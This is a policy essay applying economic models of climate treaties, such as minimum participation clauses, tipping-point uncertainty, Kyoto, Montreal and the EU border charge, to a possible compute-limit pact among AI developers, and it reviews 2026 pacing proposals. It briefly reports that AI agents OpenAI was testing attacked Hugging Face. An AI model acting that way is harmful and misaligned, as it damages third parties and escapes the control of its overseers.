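Almost all international environmental treaties have a minimum participation rule, according to McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015) in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why countries that would like to free-ride accept such a rule. In their model, countries first set the minimum and then decide whether to join, and they choose a minimum that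 leaves some countries outside the coalition.

McEvoy and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory experiment in which players agreed on a membership requirement and then decided whether to join. The requirement was highly effective when the best outcome for the group needed everyone to join. When it needed only some of them, players often deliberately blocked agreements that would have made them better off, probably because they resented free riders. In the five-player example with a minimum of four, a player who blocks the agreement gives up 4.5 and prevents the free rider from gaining 12.

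So a clause requiring all the leading developers to join looks better than one requiring most of them. Full participation is realistic for five companies, though it never was for the world's countries. But the clause gives each company a veto, and a developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated may use it.

The clause also works only if the others would abandon the treaty when the minimum wasn't met. If the fifth developer refused to join, the other four could raise their payoff from 4.5 to 9 by writing a new treaty with a minimum of four. A developer that expected this would stay out to get the 16.5. A clause that applies only when the treaty starts doesn't stop members from leaving later. To prevent that, the treaty would also have to lapse if membership fell below the minimum.

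### A catastrophe threshold

In the basic model, making the danger worse doesn't add members. The result can be very different if the harm comes all at once when total activity crosses a threshold. If everybody knows the threshold and the group is just on the safe side of it, any player that relaxed its restraint would cause a catastrophe that it would suffer too. In Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the prospect of that catastrophe can enforce a treaty without a court.

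Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and announced how much they meant to contribute, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each version of the game.

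When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was fixed, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all ten groups suffered the loss, and average contributions fell from 151 chips to 77. With a known threshold and a fixed loss, 98% of students contributed at least what they had pledged, compared with 18% when only the threshold was uncertain.

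With a threshold of 150 chips, each student's fair share is ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. A student who kept back the expensive ones would save €5 but cause a loss of €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more expensive chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. Every chip also pays €0.05, so contributing an expensive chip returns €0.20 on average and costs €1.

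*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calculates that cooperation can hold if the range is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, or 15/(1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg then tested five ranges on another 500 students, again with ten groups of ten for each.

| Possible threshold (chips) | Width of the range | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss |
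|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was only ten chips wider, every group suffered the loss.

These students played once, whereas developers would see what the others did and could adjust. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six contributed over ten rounds. When the threshold was known to be $120, 90% of groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% reached $120, the middle of the range. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to $108–132, 70% reached $120, although with ten groups per version the improvement wasn't statistically significant.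 With a less precise warning of $84–156, 40% did.

The same team's experiment with 750 people in groups of five is closer to the AI case. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell varied how much the group had to give up. Every group reached a known threshold when that took half of the players' money, but only 64% did when it took three quarters. When the threshold was uncertain, 80% of groups reached the middle of the range in the easier case and 28% in the harder one. Other groups started with the easier uncertain target and learned halfway through that they would probably need to give three quarters. They contributed more after the warning, but only 28–36% reached the new midpoint, depending on how precise the warning was.

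Something similar could happen to a compute limit. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to build a catastrophically dangerous model, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the amount may fall over time. Signatories might then learn that a limit they had found hard to accept was no longer strict enough.

Barrett and Dannenberg's formula offers one reason for optimism. The tolerable range grows in proportion to the loss, so a loss of €95 instead of €15 would make cooperation possible even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. If all five developers believed that crossing a threshold could kill everyone, they might restrain themselves without knowing where it was. But the experiments never tried a loss above €20, and developers disagree about whether such a threshold exists.

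### Uncertainty about the danger and learning after signing

Even without a threshold, the players may not know how much good their restraint does. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this with the all-or-nothing model, where the stable size is cost divided by benefit, rounded up. Suppose restraint costs 9 and brings everyone a benefit of 6 if AI is very dangerous, or 2 if it is less so. If the players know which is true, the stable size is two in the dangerous case and five in the milder one, which averages 3.5 if the cases are equally likely. If the players never find out, they go by the average benefit of 4, and the stable size is three. Kolstad finds that this kind of uncertainty generally tends to make agreements smaller, apart from small differences due to rounding.

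More often, parties sign first and learn later. The signatories can then wait to see whether the danger justifies restraint. If the dangerous case has even odds, this makes the agreement smaller still. Five signatories would get 11 each on average, but one that left would get 12, because the other four would still restrain themselves in the dangerous case. Only an agreement of two is stable. If the chance of the dangerous case is 20%, five signatories would get 5 each on average and a leaver would get 4.8. Agreements of five and of two are then both stable, while without learning the stable size would be four. So promising to revise a pact as evidence comes in could make the agreement larger or smaller, and even when the larger one is stable, the parties may end up with the smaller one.

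Uncertainty about who will gain or lose may help more. Kolstad describes a model by Na and Shin in which three countries look identical until they learn their own costs and benefits. All three will cooperate before they learn this, but one or more may want to leave afterwards. Kolstad doesn't find this advantage in general in his own model, where countries have only one chance to commit. If Na and Shin are right, though, developers should find it easier to agree while they can't tell which of them a limit would hurt most. The estimates of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's compute overlap, so neither can be sure it is ahead, whereas a developer with a clear lead would know what it was giving up.

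## How partial climate agreements have held up in practice

Economists have few agreements on which to test these models. Harstad counts only two global climate agreements, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, and considers that too few to learn much from. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the EU's carbon market and a recent attempt to charge ships for their emissions add some evidence. The main questions in each case are how far members went beyond what they would have done anyway, and what happened when a country stayed out or left.

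### Kyoto

Kyoto set binding caps on the greenhouse gas emissions of 37 industrialized countries and the European Community, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008–2012. China, India and other developing countries had no caps. In 1999, before the treaty took effect, Barrett wrote that its negotiators had made a mistake by concentrating on targets and timetables instead of on how to get countries to join and comply. He thought the treaty might achieve less than people expected or never take effect.

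The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Its Senate had voted 95–0 in 1997 against any treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. President Clinton's government signed anyway without asking the Senate to ratify, and President Bush rejected the treaty in 2001. This nearly kept Kyoto from taking effect, because its minimum participation clause required ratification by 55 countries, including industrialized countries with at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The US accounted for 36% and Russia for 17%, so without the US, the others couldn't reach 55% unless Russia joined.

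In 2001, the other parties to the Kyoto Protocol roughly doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. Russia ratified in 2004, which finally brought the protocol into effect. Its cap was equal to its 1990 emissions, but its economy had shrunk so much since then that it was already emitting about a third less. Its commitment therefore required no new cuts, and it had spare emission permits to sell.

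Kyoto's members weakened their commitments after the US left, as the basic model predicts, but they did so to win over countries whose ratification the entry-into-force clause had made essential. A developer with a veto over a compute pact might likewise hold out for a higher limit rather than refuse to sign.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level. They rose instead, and in December 2011 a new government announced that Canada would withdraw, which took effect a year later, just before the first period ended. Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30% added as a penalty. This resembles Getting-Even, the strategy in which a cheat makes amends before cooperation resumes. But each country had to agree to its own cap for the next period, so one that faced the penalty could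 refuse a new cap or leave. The countries that stayed met their targets, some by buying permits from others.

In the second period, from 2013 to 2020, Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no binding caps. That left the EU, Australia and a few smaller countries, which together produced about 15% of the world's emissions. Their amendment to the treaty took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. If the EU counts as one player, the coalition was nearly as small as the basic model predicts. It probably achieved little beyond what its members had already planned, since the EU's cap matched a 20% cut it had written into its own law in 2009.

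*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, 2012) estimates Kyoto's effect using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. Countries may have ratified because they expected their emissions to fall anyway, so the paper uses membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto caps. Membership reflects a general willingness to join treaties but shouldn't affect emissions directly. The paper finds that having a cap reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which includes the emissions from making the goods it imports. Imported emissions rose by about 14 percentage points relative to domestic ones.

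This is leakage, and on these estimates it cancelled the whole gain. The data end before the first period began, so they cover only countries' preparations. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 also increased imports from a country without a cap, although other countries without caps bought more Chinese goods too. The AI equivalent would be a pact whose members report less capability research while the work moves to data centres that the pact doesn't cover.

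### Montreal

The Montreal Protocol was far more successful. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community, including the main producers, agreed that by 1998 they would halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the most important ozone-destroying chemicals. Three years later the parties decided to phase them out by 2000, with extra time for developing countries. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined.

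American estimates support Barrett's view that industrial countries had reason to ban these chemicals even if they acted alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol's cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the US had made the cuts alone, it would still have gained more than $1.3 trillion.

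The protocol also had a participation threshold, which probably mattered less. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. When it took effect in January 1989, the countries that had ratified it accounted for around four fifths of consumption.

The Montreal Protocol banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. Barrett explains that such trade sanctions can turn the decision to join into a coordination problem, in which a country prefers to join if enough others do. Once the main producers had joined, a country that stayed out had few places left to buy CFCs. The ban also limited leakage, because a producer that moved to a non-member country couldn't export to members. It is hard to tell how many countries joined because of the ban, since those that joined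 to avoid it were never subject to it.

China and India could make CFCs for their own large markets, and the trade ban alone didn't bring them into the Montreal Protocol. In 1990, the parties set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, so the money seems to have mattered. But Barrett argues that side payments have almost no effect on how much cooperation countries can enforce. In his account, the fund mainly shifted the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts in poor ones.

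People have long disagreed about whether the Montreal Protocol succeeded mainly because cheap substitutes for CFCs were available. Some think the treaty followed the industry's interests. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986, and companies that could make substitutes stood to charge more for them once CFCs were banned. Others think regulation produced the substitutes. DuPont had cut back its search for them in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and many of the cheapest replacements appeared only after governments had committed to cuts.

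Both views are partly right. Before most substitutes were on sale, the Environmental Protection Agency already estimated the benefits at about 170 times the costs, so the US had a reason to sign even without cheap substitutes. But cheap substitutes probably explain how the parties could agree to phase out CFCs within three years of agreeing to halve them.

Compute limits lack this advantage. New coolants let people keep their refrigerators without damaging the ozone layer, so innovation made the ozone agreement both easier to keep and more effective. Better algorithms would also make a compute limit easier to keep, but they would make it less effective, because developers could use them to build the more capable models that the limit was supposed to delay.

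### Paris

Paris dropped Kyoto's negotiated caps. Each country writes its own pledge and has to submit a new one every five years, but the treaty doesn't oblige it to meet the pledge. Harstad calls this pledge-and-review. Almost every country joined, and in Harstad's models shallow agreements like this can attract more members than deep ones. In terms of the basic model, a country could pledge the one unit of restraint it would have chosen anyway and still be a member in good standing. Even the duty to submit a pledge on time is weak, as about 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline.

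The US withdrew from the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026. No other country followed it out in 2020, but this doesn't prove that the agreement is strong, because the members owe each other so little that a government saves almost nothing by leaving, and the others have little to withdraw in response. At the annual UN climate summit in November 2026, governments failed to reach any agreement, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

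### The EU's carbon market and border charge

The EU's carbon market is more demanding than the Paris Agreement, but it isn't self-enforcing. Since 2005, the EU has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry, and companies need a tradable permit for every tonne they emit. If a member state refused to apply the rules, the EU's court could fine it. The market is therefore weak evidence about whether sovereign states would keep such a limit voluntarily, but better evidence about how outsiders respond when one large bloc limits its own emissions.

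Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein joined the EU's carbon market in 2008, and Switzerland linked its own market to it in 2020. The UK dropped out when it left the EU and set up a separate market. In January 2026, the EU's climate commissioner announced formal negotiations on linking the UK and EU markets, according to *The State of Border Carbon Adjustments 2026* (Triplicane, Cosbey and colleagues, 2026).

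To stop heavy industry from moving to countries without a carbon price, the EU gave companies many of their permits for free. It is now gradually replacing these free permits with a border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the emissions from producing these goods. The first payments are due in September 2027. The charge follows the EU's carbon price but is reduced while domestic producers still get free permits. Importers can also deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

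This deduction gives other governments a reason to set their own carbon price. Suppose the charge is €80 a tonne and Turkey has no carbon price. The EU collects €80 on each tonne emitted in making the steel it imports from Turkey. If Turkey introduces a price of €50, its treasury gets €50 and the EU gets €30. The total charge on that steel stays the same, so Turkey gains revenue without making its exports to the EU less competitive.

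Fischer and Mehling's *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM* (2026) reports that the number of carbon taxes and markets outside the EU rose from 32 in 2019, when the European Commission announced the border charge, to 57 in August 2025. Newer ones include those of India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam, according to Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* (2026).

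Some of these governments would have acted anyway, so the count alone doesn't show what the border charge achieved. Researchers at Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, therefore used data on 163 countries from 2014 to 2025 to compare countries by how much they export to the EU in the sectors the charge covers. They found that the more exposed countries became significantly more likely to adopt carbon pricing after the 2019 announcement. A worldwide trend towards carbon pricing wouldn't by itself produce that difference.

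Some countries may be preparing to join the EU rather than responding to the charge, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The most exposed countries include Albania, Ukraine, Serbia, North Macedonia and Montenegro, where the charge covers goods that make up 27% of all exports. All five are candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt its carbon market to join. Bruegel found that lower-income countries barely responded to the charge, probably because they lacked the money and administrative capacity. Mozambique is among the most exposed of these, with 8.9% of its exports affected, essentially all from one aluminium smelter.

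Economists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) modelled how trading partners would respond to the EU's carbon price on imports. PIK's *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026) names Canada, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea as the likeliest to adopt carbon pricing. If they did, the world would avoid 73% more carbon dioxide emissions than if the EU acted alone. The simulation uses trade data for 43 countries and 56 economic sectors, so it shows what governments would gain by adopting a carbon price, not what they have done. South Korea has had a carbon market since 2015, so the EU can at most bring about a higher price there.

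Fischer and Mehling estimate that the charge directly covers only between 0.15% and 0.6% of global emissions, while new or expanded carbon pricing in Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Turkey and Vietnam could cover a further 12.5%. They think the charge's influence on such policies may already be its most important effect on the climate. But the 12.5% is potential coverage, and a government can cover a lot of emissions at a very low price. The average carbon price worldwide is only about $21 a tonne, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026).

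Governments can also reverse these policies. Canada abolished its federal fuel charge in April 2025, which contributed to a 20% fall in carbon tax revenue worldwide, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. The EU's border charge doesn't apply to petrol burned in Canada, so it gave the Canadian government no reason to keep the fuel charge. Large trading partners can also bargain over the border charge. Triplicane and colleagues describe a trade agreement concluded in January 2026 under which India gets any flexibility that the EU grants another country.

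Europe's restraint alone would not have given Turkey a reason to introduce a carbon price. Members of an early compute pact could hope for a similar response from outsiders only if they controlled something outsiders wanted as much as foreign steelmakers want European customers.

### Shipping and the hostile outsider

Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, with 63 countries in favour, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Large ships would have to meet increasingly strict limits on the emissions from their fuel or pay for the excess. The money would go into a fund to reward ships that used the cleanest fuels and to help developing countries.

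The US walked out of the April talks. *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2025), describes how US threats then escalated. The government first warned of "reciprocal measures" against supporters of the framework. On the eve of the October session that was supposed to adopt it, the government published a list of penalties that countries backing it could face: port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions. ENGINE's *US renews threat against IMO states backing net zero framework* adds that the sanctions could target individual officials.

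Saudi Arabia then proposed a one-year postponement, which passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions (Argus, *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing*, 2025). Some of the 57 countries in favor had supported the framework in April, and Greece and Cyprus, both EU members, abstained. Some delegates told Argus that outside pressure influenced the result more than concerns about the text did.

The delay didn't produce a consensus. In spring 2026, 55 countries supported the framework and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, according to IFSMA's *Progress with Net Zero Framework*. Adoption by vote requires a two-thirds majority, and 55 of 106 is just over half. On 4 December 2026, the IMO ended its latest session without holding the vote. Its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate implementation, as Gao (2026) reports in *Global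 shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*.

The members agreed instead on an outline for a new, weaker text. The original framework had two sets of emission limits, one stricter than the other, and the cost to a ship depended on which it missed. The outline starts with a single set, leaves the numbers open and doesn't specify when the second would begin. Companies could also invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that these investments could earn a return, so a company might profit from missing its target. Talks resume in April 2027, and ships wouldn't have to comply before 2030.

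The basic model doesn't account for what the US did. In the model, outsiders benefit from every unit of the signatories' restraint, so they have no reason to obstruct it. But the US, a large oil producer, expected to lose from a global carbon price and was willing to punish countries that supported one.

A small agreement has little protection against penalties on its members. In the five-player example, any penalty for being a member would drive out the third signatory, and a penalty of slightly more than half a unit would end the agreement. If a group of governments tried to limit compute against US wishes, the US could threaten their supply of chips, most of which come from American designers.

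Beveridge & Diamond note that the EU's own rules on shipping emissions remain in place because the IMO did not adopt the framework. If it had, the EU would have considered changing them. The narrower arrangement lasted while the wider one stalled, although the EU already had a legal system to enforce its rules.

### How well the model fits

Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. A VoxEU column from about 2010 concludes that climate negotiators have confirmed this "with depressing regularity", and the Paris Agreement also fits the pattern. The Montreal Protocol is both broad and deep, but its rich members had strong reasons to act alone, and its poorer members received money to join. None of these agreements led many countries to make large sacrifices against their own interest.

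The model's prediction of three members has much less support. Dozens of countries took on caps under Kyoto, and its second period counts as a small coalition only if the EU is treated as one player. The model's explanation for why agreements stay small, that a member soon saves more by leaving than it loses, has held up better. But the model leaves out another cause of the actual departures, which is changes of government. It treats each country as a single player whose preferences never change, yet the US and Canada both abandoned commitments after a new government took office. Dominguez also listed changes of government among the reasons for the shipping deadlock. A compute pact that makes sense for every signatory today could still lose one after the next election, or when a company replaces its chief executive.

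The model also assumes there is only one agreement, although the EU, for example, has its own carbon market alongside the global treaties. According to research described in the VoxEU column, a second coalition helps very little when there are many countries, because nearly all of them are still outside both coalitions, but it can make a noticeable difference when there are few players.

The eight leading AI developers are few enough for this to matter. In the basic model, a pact among three of the five American companies would secure 18% of the possible joint gain. If Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI formed a separate pact, the total would rise to 37%. Both pacts would be stable without any agreement between the two groups. However, the calculation treats all eight developers as identical, and the Chinese ones have far less compute to limit.

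## Whether the parties are companies or governments

The models of climate agreements treat each country as one player. An AI pact could have two kinds of party, because a few companies train the most capable AI models and a few governments make the laws those companies must follow. Companies could agree on a limit among themselves, or governments could impose one on companies that never agreed to it.

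In 2026, developers and the White House proposed several plans for controlling the pace of AI. None of the main plans is based on a compute limit, though some could include one.

### What a company can promise

A developer decides when its training runs start and how many chips they get, so it can slow down almost at once. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic postponed the long first stage of its next model's training, called pretraining, from November to January, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

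Staying slow is much harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that held back for a year while its rivals carried on would probably lose its place at the frontier.

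Investors may also object, though there is little sign of it yet. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, and its shares rose about 8% on the morning it announced the delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since a delay of a few weeks costs shareholders little. But a cap on the proportion of compute used for research might not alarm investors either, because the developer could use the freed chips to serve paying customers.

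A company can't make promises about chips it doesn't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. If Anthropic gave up a third of its rented capacity, the cloud company could rent the same chips to a rival, and total capability research might not fall at all. The owners of the chips would have to sign too to prevent this leakage.

All this makes conditional promises attractive. An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as saying that it expects to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably do the same. The promise works like a minimum participation clause. But it is easy to make, and every developer could make it without any of them slowing down.

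### What a government can promise

A pact among American developers wouldn't have to be self-enforcing like an agreement between countries, which nobody can fine for breaking their promises. The US could make the compute limit a law and fine companies that broke it. The five American developers with the most compute would have to follow the law whether or not it suited them. So would Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own many of the chips, and any company that entered the market later.

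The basic model shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose there are eight identical developers, five American and three Chinese, and each government wants the best total payoff for its own developers and ignores the payoffs of the other country's. The US government would then require five units of restraint from each American developer, and the Chinese government would require three from each Chinese one.

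| Who sets the limit | Restraint by each American developer | Restraint by each Chinese developer | Total restraint | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0% |
| Three American companies, by agreement | 3 for members, 1 for the other two | 1 | 14 | 18% |
| The US government alone | 5 | 1 | 28 | 51% |
| Each government separately | 5 | 3 | 34 | 69% |
| Both governments, by treaty | 8 | 8 | 64 | 100% |

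A US law would achieve almost three times as much as a voluntary pact among three companies, even if China did nothing. Separate laws in the US and China would achieve more than two thirds of the possible gain without a treaty.

A treaty would also be stable. It would raise the American developers' total payoff from 107.5 to 160 and the Chinese developers' from 88.5 to 96, and neither government would want to leave because both would then return to the lower figures. But the Chinese developers would have to increase their restraint from three units to eight, so China would gain only 7.5, compared with 52.5 for the US, and could reasonably ask for better terms.

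These figures are too favorable to governments. They rest on the assumption that a government sees restraint as a benefit, when it may think the danger exaggerated or want the best AI for its armed forces. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, observes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A government also depends on the companies to learn what they plan to train. And a treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the US Senate, which no president asked to ratify the Kyoto Protocol.

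### From an open letter to a White House accord

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Their signatures don't commit their employers to anything, and the signatories asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown. But they include senior people at rival companies, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

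Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps, which needn't come in strict order:

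- Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The second step is close to an early pact, and the third is close to a wider treaty. A compute limit would be one way to limit the rate of progress, but Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disagrees with him in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. It prefers a cap on the compute that developers use for AI research, which is the only compute limit in this debate.

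On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a list of voluntary safety commitments, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and independent reviews by their boards. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

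The accord had no dates until December. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reports that each company has now agreed to set up an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

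The five developers with the most compute all signed the accord, which is as much participation as anyone could expect in an early pact. They probably signed because it requires so little of them. No signatory has to train a smaller model or give up any chip-hours. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle didn't sign, and a compute limit would have to cover their chips.

### A waiting period of 14 days or 60

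On 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and pace frontier development more generally. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

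The speed limit is a waiting period of the kind that Dean and Larsen describe, for models much more capable than earlier ones. Amodei wants a law to impose it on every American developer, and suggests 60 to 90 days at first, with a government agency able to extend it. Anthropic will meanwhile wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, as an experiment. Its shorter wait fits what the models of free riding predict for a developer acting alone.

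Even a 60-day waiting period might not gain much time. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate when AI would far surpass people. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed that point by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The longer delay is about four months, while Amodei hopes for one or two years.

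AI Futures Project estimates similar delays for earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates aren't independent confirmation of Gould and Bostock's, because both come from the same model. AI Futures Project also considers its estimates very uncertain.

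It also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, which Amodei considers a serious setback, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although this figure is probably slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A developer can therefore give up much of its lead without slowing AI down much. A pact should aim to slow AI down substantially without taking much of any developer's lead, and a limit on research compute is more promising for this than a delay to a single run.

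### OpenAI's shared limits and how to measure them

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei. Its two principles, as quoted by Downes (2026) in *People must remain in control of the future*, are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a limit that rises only when safeguards improve could still hold a developer back. But somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer.

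The proposal uses perplexity, a measure that Pachocki (2026) put forward in *Perplexity and Intelligence* eight days earlier. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model's predictions of the next piece of a text are. A perplexity of two is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means a better model. On OpenAI's private test, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki places the next important range of capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they were good enough at monitoring what their models do.

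A limit on loss would cap capability rather than compute. Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit, but a limit on loss would account for them because they also reduce loss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes this point in favour of perplexity in a comment in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but points out that pretraining loss does not capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief notes that, in Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.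 Kaplan argues that if developers limited only the loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this gap. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. A cap on perplexity would therefore slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, and developers under a cap would have more reason to look for other ways to improve. A limit on all research compute would also cover reinforcement learning, so a pact could sensibly use both measures.

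The companies would also need a common test before they could agree on a number. Each measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.70 at OpenAI isn't equivalent to a loss of 0.70 at Anthropic. Chip-hours are much easier to compare.

### Competition law

Economists invented the stability test for cartels, and a compute pact between companies might well legally be a cartel. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output much like price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its purpose. Executives who take part can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If five developers agreed to delay their next models, customers would have fewer products to choose from and might pay more for them.

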